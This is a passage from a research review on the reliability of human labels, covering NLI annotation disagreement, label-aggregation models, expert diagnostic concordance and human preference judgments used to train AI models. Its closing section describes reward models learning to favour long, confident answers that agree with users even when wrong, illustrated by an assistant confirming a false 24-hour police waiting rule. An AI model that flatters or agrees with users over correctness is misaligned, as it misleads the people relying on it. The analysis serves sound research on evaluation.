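The checkers cast 18 votes on these seven examples, and 14 of them (78%) match the writer's label. Kappa, calculated from the writer and the first two checkers as Nie and colleagues do, is 0.43 instead of 0. It is too high because it corrects for agreement by chance but not for keeping only the examples on which people agreed by chance.

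The real checkers were not guessing, since they confirmed 51% of the examples and guessing would have confirmed only 26%. But 85% agreement on the surviving examples is compatible with much lower agreement on all the examples people wrote. If each checker had independently matched the writer 85% of the time on every example, about 94% of the examples would have survived. Judging how reliably people label such sentences requires the agreement before any were discarded, or at least the share that survived.

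Discarding unconfirmed examples does leave a cleaner test set. A linguist who examined 1,500 of the confirmed examples judged only 3% to 4% to be ambiguous or to have debatable labels.

### When a rule supplies the label

Researchers can try to avoid writers' mistakes by deriving the label from the edit itself. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) used this idea to test whether explanations fit a model's answers. Its examples came from a version of SNLI in which the premise is a photograph and people had explained why each label was correct. Other people rewrote the hypothesis to match the explanation, and a logical rule gave the new label.

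For example, suppose "There is a cat running" contradicts a photograph, and the explanation is that a dog is not a cat. The new hypothesis is "There is a dog running", and the rule makes it an entailment. If the original label is neutral, the explanation should have the form "X does not imply Y", where the photograph shows X but not Y. This gives two new hypotheses, one for X and one for Y.

Three workers labelled each new hypothesis against the photograph. Their labels differed from the derived labels roughly 15% to 45% of the time, depending on the kind of edit.

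| Original label | Derived label | Human label differed |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Entailment | 13.3% |
| Neutral (new hypothesis states what the photograph shows) | Entailment | 24.4% |
| Neutral (new hypothesis states what it does not show) | Neutral | 28.6% |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 46.6% |

Sia and colleagues attribute most of the mismatches to poor explanations. In one case, the hypothesis was "A dog is sitting on a porch", and the explanation was that a dog cannot run and sit at the same time. The derived label for the new hypothesis, "A dog is running on a porch", was entailment, but people called it a contradiction. Presumably the dog was running somewhere else. If so, the edit corrected the dog's action but not its location, and people were right to disagree with the derived label.

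The rule assumes that the explanation covers everything that matters to the label. This assumption is hard to meet for contradictions, because a hypothesis with two false details stays false after someone corrects one of them. It matters less for entailments, where the edit only replaces a word with an equivalent. That may be why mismatches were more than three times as common for contradictions. Sia and colleagues also cite a study by Valentino and colleagues in which only 60% of SNLI explanations were logically valid.

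But faulty edits can't be the only problem. The three workers who judged the same photograph and sentence often disagreed with each other (kappa was only 0.51), and a wrong derived label would not by itself cause that. Either they were careless or they read the sentences differently.

In their main analysis, Sia and colleagues left out the examples on which most workers rejected the derived label. On a scale from 0 to 1, one version of their test scored 0.74 for contradictions without those examples and 0.45 with them. Leaving out disputed examples can therefore change a study's conclusion as well as its reported agreement.

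### Different readings of the same sentence

Some labels depend on unstated conventions. In one passage from Adversarial NLI, Greg gives all the information he feels comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis is that he gave "some" of it. Logically, the passage entails the hypothesis, because anyone who gives all of something gives some of it. But in conversation "some" suggests "not all", so the writer labelled it a contradiction and both checkers agreed. Their unanimous label would be wrong for anyone who wanted strict logic.

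The correct label can also depend on a convention about whether the two sentences describe the same person. Kaushik and colleagues show a pair in which the first sentence describes a female athlete running on the street and the second is "A woman is sitting on a white couch". The pair is labeled "contradiction", which is right only if the athlete and the woman are the same person. If they could be different people, the pair is neutral.

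People also differ in how much they infer from a scene. In another edited pair, the premise mentions a lady with a baby and four other children, and the hypothesis "The lady has many children" is labeled an entailment. But *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?* by Chan, Amini and El-Assady (2023) includes an SNLI pair with the premise "A woman, man, and two children" and the hypothesis "A family", which is labeled neutral because the four may not be related. Each label is defensible, but by the standard used for the second pair, the children in the first may not be the lady's.

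Careful checkers should agree with each other and reject the intended label when an edit has failed, but disagree when the sentence allows two readings. The procedure for Adversarial NLI partly separates these cases, because it records when two checkers overrule the writer together and when no two people agree. With only two or three checkers, however, one careless answer can be mistaken for a second reading.

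Annotators can also agree on a label that is plainly wrong. Chan and colleagues looked only at pairs on which at least 75% of annotators agreed, to avoid mislabelled ones. They still found a pair in which a child playing with a hose was labelled as entailing that "a bird was on rocks".

### Edits written by language models

Language models can now write such variants much faster than people can. In Chan and colleagues' tool, GPT-3 suggested new pairs modelled on an unusual SNLI example. A person then chose the label and revised the suggestion, while an NLI model estimated how hard the result would be for it to learn. Because that person helped write the example, someone else would still have to check the label.

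*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both the writing and the checking. Its system looks for patterns that predict a label, such as the word "never", which goes with "contradiction" in MNLI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then edits the pattern out of an example while trying to preserve the label, whereas Kaushik's workers changed the label and left the shortcut features alone. A short program checks whether the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the relationship between the sentences is still the same. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again.

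The program can verify that a word is missing, but deciding whether the label still holds takes the same kind of judgment that divided the human checkers. Repeated attempts also add a selection effect. Suppose the second model wrongly accepts a bad edit 10% of the time. If every attempt at a difficult example is bad, the chance that one of five is accepted is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The hardest examples take the most attempts, so they are the most likely to end up with a wrong label.

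When a second model accepts an edit, the two models agree on the label, but this is not evidence of how people would label the text. Researchers could test that by asking people to label a random sample of the edits, including rejected ones, without telling them the intended label. Including the rejected edits would show how many good examples the second model discarded, and would avoid the inflated agreement that comes from testing only accepted edits.

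### Conflict or difficulty?

Crowd workers were right about 76% of the HANS pairs, while a study by Nangia and Bowman found that workers from the same platform were right about 92% of ordinary MNLI pairs. The conflict between word overlap and meaning doesn't seem to explain the gap, because people did no better on the half of the HANS pairs without it. They were right 75% of the time when the shared words pointed to the correct answer and 77% when they pointed to the wrong one.

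The models that McCoy and colleagues tested relied on the shortcut. They were almost always right when the shared words suggested the correct answer, and in most cases less than 10% accurate when the shared words suggested the wrong one. Those models are now long out of date, but their results are still a useful contrast with people's. The people in the study gave about 5,400 answers, so a large effect of conflict on their average accuracy would very likely have shown up. HANS seems to be harder than MNLI for reasons other than conflict, such as its unusual sentences.

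However, averages can hide exceptions. McCoy and colleagues mention an experiment in which people read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic". Some then said that Jerry had played the violin, although the sentence means only that he played while the violin gathered dust. Several HANS templates use similar constructions. Equal accuracy also doesn't guarantee equal agreement. At 75% accuracy, each person could be right three times out of four on every pair, or everyone could be wrong about the same quarter of the pairs.

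Gardner and colleagues tested members of their own team on original and edited versions of the same examples and compared the results. The people tested had not written the edits. For four of the datasets, the team used at least 100 original and 100 edited examples.

| Task | Score on originals | Score on edited versions |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a film review is positive | 94.3% | 93.9% |
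| Decide whether an argument supports a claim | 91.5% | 90.3% |
| Find the person or thing that a passage refers to | 95.2% | 88.4% |
| Apply a cause and effect to a new situation | 76.0% | 73.0% |

All four scores fell, but with so few examples, chance could produce differences of six points or more. The larger drops are in the two tasks where some edits added steps to the reasoning, such as changing a question about a person's name to one about the name of that person's father. In the film reviews, where the edits mainly reversed the opinion, the score hardly changed. Harder reasoning therefore seems to explain the drops better than conflicting features do, though four tasks are too few to be sure. The testers were researchers who knew that most edits change the label, so crowd workers might do worse.

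None of these studies varies conflict while keeping difficulty the same. The results do show that people can correctly judge examples whose conflicts cause models to fail. Researchers chose word overlap because models learned to rely on it, but people who understand the sentences have little reason to use it. The conflict between belief and logic in the syllogism experiment did cause many human errors, because people strongly tend to accept what they already believe. The reliability of human labels probably depends on how strongly people are drawn to the misleading feature, which a model's error rate does not measure.

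HANS contains examples that could test more cleanly whether conflicting features cause mistakes. "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor was paid by the judge" have the same words, length and grammar, and both are paired with the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". Word overlap points to the wrong answer only in the second pair. If people made more mistakes on pairs like the second, the extra mistakes would probably come from the conflict or from a general tendency to answer "entailment". The overall averages of 75% and 77% can't show whether this happens, because they combine matched templates like these with others that also differ in grammar.

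## Crowd and expert labelling records: telling mistakes from real ambiguity

Collecting many labels for each item can show which items divide people, unlike the average accuracy reported for HANS. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, asked 50 people to rate each of 500 premise-hypothesis pairs from five NLI datasets. Raters moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true", leaving it in the middle if the premise didn't settle whether the hypothesis was true. After the researchers removed unreliable raters and pairs with too few usable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

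If everyone reads a sentence pair the same way, apart from noise, the ratings should form one hump around the shared answer, while two readings should produce two humps. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both kinds of curve to most of the ratings for each pair, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. A second hump caused by random mistakes would not improve that prediction. One hump was enough for most pairs, but 20% had a substantial second one, and where the curves differed, the extra hump usually improved the prediction. For one divided pair, the answer depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

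Missing context doesn't seem to explain these splits. In a smaller study, the same researchers showed people two words, two sentences, or a paragraph followed by a sentence. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. The two-humped pattern was also more marked for sentences and paragraphs than for words. Longer texts take more effort, which could add noise, but noise alone should not strengthen that pattern. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suspect that people share a default reading of a bare word but draw on different knowledge when they have a story to interpret.

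### What a hundred labels reveal

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (2020), Nie, Zhou and Bansal introduced ChaosNLI, which has 100 new labels for each of 3,113 SNLI and MNLI examples on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The most common label changed for 25% of the SNLI examples and 32% of the MNLI ones.

Two of the examples looked equally doubtful in the original data, where each had three votes for "entailment" and two for "neutral". In one, a person is gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety with it. The new labels split 50–50. In the other, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. This time, 93 people chose "neutral" and seven chose "entailment".

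Chance could have produced the old result for the headphones. If 7% of people favour "entailment", at least three out of five will choose it about 0.3% of the time. The SNLI development set has 10,000 examples, so if all of them were as clear as the headphones, about 30 would show this result by chance. Nie, Zhou and Bansal selected the examples with 3–2 splits, where most of these chance results would be found. A list of disputed items based on only a few labels each will therefore include some that were split by chance as well as some that really divide people.

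The remaining splits were reproducible. A separate crowd gave another 100 labels to each of 200 examples from each collection, and its answers split in nearly the same proportions as the first crowd's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance between the two crowds was 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MNLI. An even split among the three labels would have been 0.38 and 0.30 away from the first crowd. Yet the two crowds' most common labels differed for 6% of the SNLI examples and 14% of the MNLI ones. When opinion is evenly divided, 100 labels give a good estimate of how divided people are but may not settle which label is most common.

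If disagreement recurs with a new crowd, it can't come mainly from independent slips. But the split alone doesn't show whether people waver or hold settled, opposing views, as with the question of whether chess is a sport. It also doesn't show that both readings are legitimate, because a similar share of people will make a tempting mistake each time.

### Asking annotators to judge their own reasons

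Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for differences between annotators' labels that arise because more than one answer is plausible. Other differences are mistakes, and you can't tell which from the labels alone. Asking annotators for their reasons can help. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) found that people gave the same label for different reasons in about 13% of the data, so annotators who agree on a label may still have interpreted the example differently.

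In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used annotators' written reasons to separate mistakes from variation. Four annotators, all trained in computational linguistics, labelled 500 of the MNLI examples from ChaosNLI. They could choose more than one label for each example and wrote a sentence to justify each label, which produced 1,933 label-reason pairs. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the pairs, including their own, without names and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it later rejected their own reason for it.

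One premise says that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece for preprints, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neutral" because the premise gives no upper limit. A third chose "contradiction" because the premise says 5 or 6 cents, and a fourth chose "entailment". The third and fourth annotators later rejected their own reasons, which left "neutral" as the only label. A careful reading of the premise resolves the apparent three-way disagreement.

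Annotators stood by 89% of their reasons. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed the errors, the average number of different labels per example fell from 1.76 to 1.50, and agreement, measured by a version of Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. When they instead kept only the reasons that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, alpha was 0.69. This second rise is partly automatic, because selecting for agreement raises measured agreement, as discarding disputed examples did in Adversarial NLI. The rise to 0.50 is more informative, because annotators could stand by a reason that nobody else accepted. Examples with two or more surviving labels are the best candidates for real ambiguity.

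The two tests can conflict. Two of the other three annotators accepted the "contradiction" that its writer had later rejected. Self-rejection is also an imperfect sign of error. An annotator who wavers may reject a defensible reason a month later, and one who misunderstands the task will probably approve their own mistake when they review it.

Unpopularity is an even weaker sign of error. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of the 100 ChaosNLI workers had chosen them. Of the 100 least popular, only 35 were errors by the self-rejection test, compared with about 15 in a random hundred. When they ranked the labels by how the other three annotators judged the reasons given for them, 47 of the lowest 100 were errors. Three trained people who could read the reasons were better at spotting mistakes than 100 people who voted, though somebody still stood by 53 of the 100 labels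 they rated lowest.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same data to estimate where the judgments of reasons differed. Their model divides the variation among four sources:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Who was judging the reason | 1.16 | 49% |
| The example | 0.94 | 40% |
| The particular pairing of writer and judge | 0.23 | 10% |
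| Who had written the reason | 0.02 | 1% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the annotators had consistent individual readings rather than varying around one shared truth. However, the largest source of variation is how readily each judge said yes, and a lenient judge and a strict one can understand a sentence in the same way. The pairings are better evidence of different interpretations, but they include people judging their own reasons, so some of that effect may be people approving what they wrote. With only four judges, all these estimates are rough. Chew and colleagues also warn that two annotators may agree because they share a shortcut, such as giving too much weight to word overlap.

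### Labelling the same items twice

Researchers who study language rarely ask people the same question again, although that is the obvious way to find out whether people have settled views. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) reports a search of an archive of more than 80,000 papers, which found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves.

They tested 200 texts that earlier annotators had disagreed on, 50 from each of four tasks. Sixteen crowd workers labelled every text twice, two weeks apart. The last column of the table estimates the share of the disagreement due to wavering, as with the parachute. The estimate is the rate at which one person's answers changed divided by the rate at which two people's answers differed.

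| Task | Two people agreed | One person agreed with themselves | Share due to wavering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or neither? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 85% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 66% |
| Does a phrase refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 82% |

Wavering accounts for most of the disagreement in every task, compared with about 40% to 50% for the middling items in the category experiments. Crowd workers may have been less careful than the students, and carelessness looks the same as honest wavering in these figures. The stable share is largest in NLI, at about a third, which fits the finding that NLI annotators have lasting individual tendencies.

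The result also qualifies a claim in an earlier version of Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe's study, *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023). Its annotators could choose several labels but chose just one in 83% of their responses. The researchers took this as a sign that labels vary mostly because people differ from one another, rather than because each person is uncertain. But choosing one label only shows that someone settled on an answer that day, and Hampton's students were often sure of a category judgment one week and unsure the next.

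Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use retests to sort disagreements by cause. If people disagreed with each other but repeated their own answers, that would suggest different perspectives. If they changed their answers, that would suggest an ambiguous or difficult text, or poor work. To test this, two researchers classified the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They agreed poorly with each other, with agreement scores between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task, and their final classifications had no significant relation to the measured agreement rates. The scheme therefore remains unconfirmed, but the classifications were too unreliable to be strong evidence against it. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, point out that people reason in a circle when they infer from disagreement that a task is subjective,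 then use its supposed subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is error.

Relabelling only the disputed items takes less work, but the results are easy to misread. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, had three people rate how subjective 1,000 texts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Four months later, two of them rated 250 of the texts again, including 220 that had received sharply conflicting scores. The two people's new ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, higher than the correlation between either person's new and earlier ratings (0.58 and 0.42).

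Gailit and colleagues had chosen most of these texts because the first scores were far apart, so agreement would have risen even if the scores had changed only through chance day-to-day variation. The rise therefore does not show that time or experience had brought the two people's judgments together. The new correlation is close to the 0.63 that they had originally reached across all 1,000 texts, so on a second reading the most disputed texts seemed to divide them about as much as ordinary ones. Some of the original conflict may also have come from the third person, who used the two ends of the scale far more than the others and did not return.

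People may also change their answers because they are learning. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the original 30 again. Ten were experts (psychologists and communication specialists), and the other 15 were adolescents, parents and teachers.

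| Krippendorff's alpha | Everyone | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With themselves | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| With each other, first round | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| With each other, second round | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

These figures are low even though they give partial credit when two sets of techniques overlap. Some of the changes look like refinement. People often replaced "liking", a vague technique that they kept only 41% of the time when relabelling, with the more specific "labelling". A language model also predicted the majority labels on the other dialogues slightly better when given 30 examples from the second round than when given the first-round versions, scoring 0.54 instead of 0.52. Annotators also became more certain of their answers, but agreement between non-experts did not improve, so rising confidence is poor evidence that people are converging on the right labels.

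People may repeat some parts of a task more reliably than others. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert segmented and labelled each of three Sumerian myths three times over several months. The boundaries were more stable than the labels, but the study had only one reader, so the result is useful only for deciding what to test next.

### Models that weigh the annotators

A project with several labels per item usually has to combine them. Majority voting counts everyone equally, even if some people are much more accurate than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates without knowing the right answers. Their example used anaesthetists who had assessed the same patients.

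The model assumes that each item has one true label. Let π(*k*) be the share of items whose true label is *k*, and let θᵢ(*k*, *l*) be the probability that annotator *i* answers *l* when the truth is *k*. If *y*ᵢⱼ is the answer that annotator *i* gave to item *j*, then

P(truth of item *j* is *k* | all answers) ∝ π(*k*) × ∏ᵢ θᵢ(*k*, *y*ᵢⱼ)

The calculation usually starts from the majority labels. It estimates each person's error rates by comparing their answers with those labels, uses the error rates to recompute the probability of each label, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize. An annotator who often confuses two labels loses influence only on those labels.

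Whitehill and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added the difficulty of the item. In their model, known as GLAD,

P(annotator *i* labels item *j* correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢβⱼ))

Here αᵢ is the annotator's ability and βⱼ, which is always positive, is how easy the item is. An annotator with zero ability is guessing between two labels, and so is everyone when βⱼ is close to zero. On an easy item, even modest ability gives a high chance of being right.

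Both models work well when people make their mistakes independently, but they can fail badly when most people follow the same misleading cue. Suppose a user wants to sort by shape, but three of five annotators sort by colour. Shape and colour conflict in 10% of the examples, and everyone also slips 3% of the time. The majority labels follow colour wherever the two conflict. Measured against those labels, the annotators who sort by colour appear to be 97% accurate, and those who sort by shape only 87.6%.

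Now take a blue square on which the three say B and the two say A. If both labels are equally common and mistakes are symmetrical, the Dawid–Skene odds in favour of B are

(0.97/0.03)³ × (0.124/0.876)² ≈ 677 to 1

The model is therefore 99.9% certain of the wrong label. The raw votes, three against two, at least showed that something was in dispute.

Allowing for difficulty does not rescue the right answer. In GLAD, with both labels equally likely beforehand, the logarithm of the odds for B is

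βⱼ × (3α_colour − 2α_shape)

A low βⱼ brings the odds closer to even, so the model can represent the blue square as hard. But βⱼ is never negative, so it can't change the answer from B to A. Only the abilities could do that, and the people who sort by colour have higher estimated ability because the majority agrees with them. If all five people sort by colour, the model estimates that the blue square is easy.

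The same risk applies to tools that screen annotators. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) describes software that scores annotators by their agreement with themselves and with others. In one project on news articles, replacing a low-scoring annotator raised average alpha from 0.40 to 0.47. That annotator may well have been careless, but in the example with the blue squares, the lowest scorers are the ones who follow the intended rule, and replacing them with people who sort by colour would also raise agreement.

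Check questions with known answers can catch someone using the wrong feature only if the features conflict in some of them. ChaosNLI screened its workers with examples on which more than 95% of people had agreed. Such examples catch people who aren't trying, but someone who sorts by colour would pass any number of checks made from red squares and blue circles. Even if the right answer to every example were known, a single accuracy score wouldn't reveal the problem, because that person would score about 88% while getting nearly every conflicting example wrong.

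### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a way to overrule a mistaken majority without knowing any of the correct answers. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Then they choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this also tend to know that others will get it wrong, while people who say yes have little reason to expect disagreement. Both groups therefore predict a high share of yes answers. The actual share is lower, so the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular.

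A simplified version of the argument shows why this works. Suppose everyone knows that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would say yes if it weren't. People don't know whether it is, so their individual predictions fall between 60% and 90%, depending on how likely they think it is, and so does the average prediction. If Philadelphia is not the capital, the actual share saying yes is 60%, below the average prediction. If it is, the actual share is 90%, above the average prediction. In both cases, the correct answer is more popular than people predicted on average.

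The method made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It should work well for examples like the whale, where people who know the biological rule can also see why others would say "fish".

The method helps less when the minority doesn't realise it is a minority. Suppose 60% of annotators sort by colour and 40% by shape, and each group expects 80% of people to share its view. The average predicted share for colour is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20%, or 56%. The actual share is 60%, so the method chooses colour, as a majority vote would. People who misread an ambiguous digit are probably in this position, because they have no reason to suspect that another reading exists.

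The surprisingly popular method also requires that a minority give a different answer. In AmbiBench, everyone sorted by negation when the instruction didn't name a feature, so no other answer could have been surprisingly popular. The method is also designed for facts that some people know better than others, and nobody has better information about whether a rug is furniture, or about which feature an asker has in mind but hasn't mentioned.

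### Keeping disputes visible

Some researchers have tried to improve the labelling process instead of correcting the labels afterwards. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) observed that people often work out what a category means while labelling. Someone picking out web pages about travel may not have thought about luggage shops until one appears, and may decide differently about the next one. When people experienced in machine learning labelled the same pages twice, four weeks apart, they gave only about four in five pages the same label both times.

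One research interface lets people sort items under "yes", "no" and "could be", and gather similar items into named groups within each. Someone who changes their mind about luggage shops can then move the whole group at once. In a controlled study, people labelled more consistently with this interface than with ordinary labelling. It helps when a labeller's criterion changes during the work, but it doesn't show which criterion the person requesting the labels wants.

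Revolt, a system by Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017), extends the idea to crowds. Several workers label each item. If they disagree or are unsure, they explain their answers, read each other's explanations and put the item into a category that describes what it is. The asker then decides how to label each category. For instance, if workers disagreed about whether cartoon cats count as cats, the asker would receive a group called "cartoon cats" and could label them all at once. In experiments, Revolt produced high-quality labels without detailed guidelines, but at a higher cost than ordinary crowd labelling. The asker recovers some of that cost if they later want a different boundary, because they can relabel the groups without new work by the crowd.

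This suits the blue square particularly well, since the workers only have to notice that two rules are possible, not guess which one was intended. Revolt relies on disagreement to detect the problem, however, so it would miss a cue that misleads everyone in the same way.

Other projects let annotators discuss their disagreements. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues had crowd workers do this in two tasks, one with fairly objective answers and one that involved recognising sarcasm. Discussion increased accuracy but settled only some cases. The outcome depended partly on how far apart the workers were at the start and why they disagreed. Workers can easily point out a word that someone missed, but they may have no further evidence to offer if they hear a different tone in the same remark.

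A dispute that remains after careful discussion is thus more likely to be real ambiguity. It is riskier to infer that a dispute settled by discussion was a mistake, because people may also give way to a confident colleague. Krippendorff's warning about coders who settle doubts by consensus applies here. A project that keeps the labels from before the discussion can still measure how far people agreed independently.

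### Do experts still disagree?

Linguists made very few errors on HANS, where the grammar makes the answer clear. Pathologists also have written criteria and years of training, but some of their cases are borderline between two diagnoses.

In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore and colleagues (2015) gave 115 American pathologists 60 cases each, from a total of 240. Each case was a single slide, and three specialists had set the reference diagnosis by consensus.

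| Reference diagnosis | Pathologists who gave the same diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% |
| Atypia | 48% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% |

Atypia is a diagnosis for tissue that looks abnormal but does not meet the criteria for carcinoma in situ. Its features can conflict when the cells look like those of carcinoma in situ but occupy too small an area to qualify. For cases of atypia, 35% of the readings were milder than the reference diagnosis and 17% were more severe, so the pathologists weren't all making the same mistake.

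Pathologists who read more breast cases each week matched the reference somewhat more often. But the three specialists who set the reference had been unanimous on only 75% of the cases before they conferred. On some slides, the reference diagnosis was therefore a settled disagreement, so a mismatch with it is not always a mistake. The study also included far more atypia than pathologists normally see, and they could not ask for another slide or a second opinion, so its overall agreement of 75% does not describe everyday practice.

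In a follow-up, *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, Jackson and colleagues (2017) had some of the pathologists read the same slides again at least nine months later. The pathologists repeated their own diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer and 53% of the time for atypia. Two different pathologists agreed on atypia 43% of the time. Since pathologists differed from their own earlier readings of atypia nearly as often as they differed from each other, much of the disagreement seems to come from individuals judging the same slide inconsistently, not from different views of what atypia is.

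## Comparing AI answers when style and substance conflict

Pathologists know they are meant to judge the diagnosis, even when they disagree about it. People who choose the better of two AI answers to a question often get less guidance and decide for themselves what "better" means.

Developers use these choices both to test models and to train them. Chatbot Arena, for example, ranks models by the votes of users who compare answers from two of them. For training, a common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect people's choices and fit a reward model to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score *R*, and usually puts the probability that people choose answer *a* over answer *b* at

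*P*(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*R*(*b*) − *R*(*a*)))

The developers then train the AI system to write answers with high scores, and this can magnify people's slight preferences. If people choose a confident answer over a hesitant one 60% of the time, the confident answer scores only 0.41 higher, but a system that always gave the higher-scoring answer would sound confident every time.

When people compare AI answers, length, polish, confidence and agreement with the user are all shortcut features. Someone who knows a subject can usually say more about it, explain it clearly and have good reason to sound sure. Agreeing with users is right whenever they are right. But a language model can write long, fluent and confident prose that is wrong, so these features can conflict with correctness.

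Suppose a user writes that their brother hasn't come home, and asks what to do during the 24 hours before they can report him missing. One answer is "You dont have to wait, call the police now." In the other, the assistant sympathises, confirms that the police need 24 hours, and sets out a tidy plan to phone his friends, try the hospitals and find a recent photograph. This answer is longer, warmer and better written, and it agrees with the user, but it is wrong because there is generally no waiting period. If the criterion is correctness, labellers should choose the short answer, and each labeller who chooses the long one pushes the reward model towards the wrong features.

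### Factual errors in fluent prose

Wu and Aji (*Style Over Substance*, 2023) deliberately created conflicts between style and substance. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, then edited the answers by hand where necessary. Some answers contained factual errors and others had spelling or grammatical mistakes, and each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. One answer with major factual errors advises people under stress to drink ten cups of coffee a day and take up "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

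Two groups of judges compared pairs of answers to questions. They were given no reference material and could call a tie. One group was 377 American crowd workers, who had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting a choice. The other was 20 people with a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country, who took about two minutes per pair. Wu and Aji call the graduates experts, but chose them for their English rather than their knowledge of the topics.

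Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess. Each type of answer started at about 1,000 points and gained points when it was chosen over another type.

| Type of answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
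| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

If one type of answer is rated *D* points above another, it should win 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) of their comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. A long answer with several major errors should therefore beat a short correct one 58% of the time by the crowd's ratings, but only 31% of the time by the experts'. The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, or about 33 for each type of answer, so their figures are rough. The two groups' choices barely agreed beyond chance, with a kappa of 0.08.

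To check whether the crowd workers had noticed the errors but cared more about detail, Wu and Aji had people rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. The crowd's accuracy ratings were 963 for short correct answers and 955 for short answers with several major errors. Most crowd workers had apparently either missed the errors or not read closely enough to find them. Two 100-word answers take nearly a minute to read at an ordinary pace, so the 20-second delay could not ensure that anyone read both.

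### Pairs with a clear answer

People agreed much more in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023). Its dataset, LLMBar, has 419 pairs in which one answer follows the user's instruction and the other doesn't. In the 319 adversarial pairs, the answer that fails often looks better. The researchers made some of these by pairing a weak model's answer to the user's instruction with a more polished answer to a similar instruction. If the user had asked for a poem's rhyme scheme, for example, the polished answer might be an elegant summary of the poem.

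Zeng and colleagues dropped a candidate for the adversarial set if ChatGPT chose the right answer in most of eight attempts. They then read the remaining pairs and rewrote or discarded any in which neither answer was objectively better. Two co-authors who had not prepared the collection then judged each of 80 sampled pairs, choosing the answer that better followed the instruction. The researchers mention no time limit. The two judges agreed on 94% of the sample, including 57 of the 60 adversarial pairs and 18 of the 20 others. If their mistakes were independent, each judge would have been right about 97% of the time.

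Careful people can therefore judge correctly even when the wrong answer is attractive, though these judges probably expected the trick. A model trained on other people's choices won't necessarily be as accurate. One reward model, trained on human choices from an earlier dataset, AlpacaFarm, was right on only 38% of the adversarial pairs.

Human agreement was 66% in AlpacaFarm and 63% in MT-Bench, both earlier collections. Zeng and colleagues argue that many of those pairs have no objectively better answer, so people choose by taste. Removing such pairs from LLMBar also removed many disagreements, much as discarding disputed sentences raised agreement in Adversarial NLI. The 94% agreement on LLMBar shows that people can settle a conflict that has a clear answer, but it doesn't measure how many conflicts have one.

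### Answers that agree with the user

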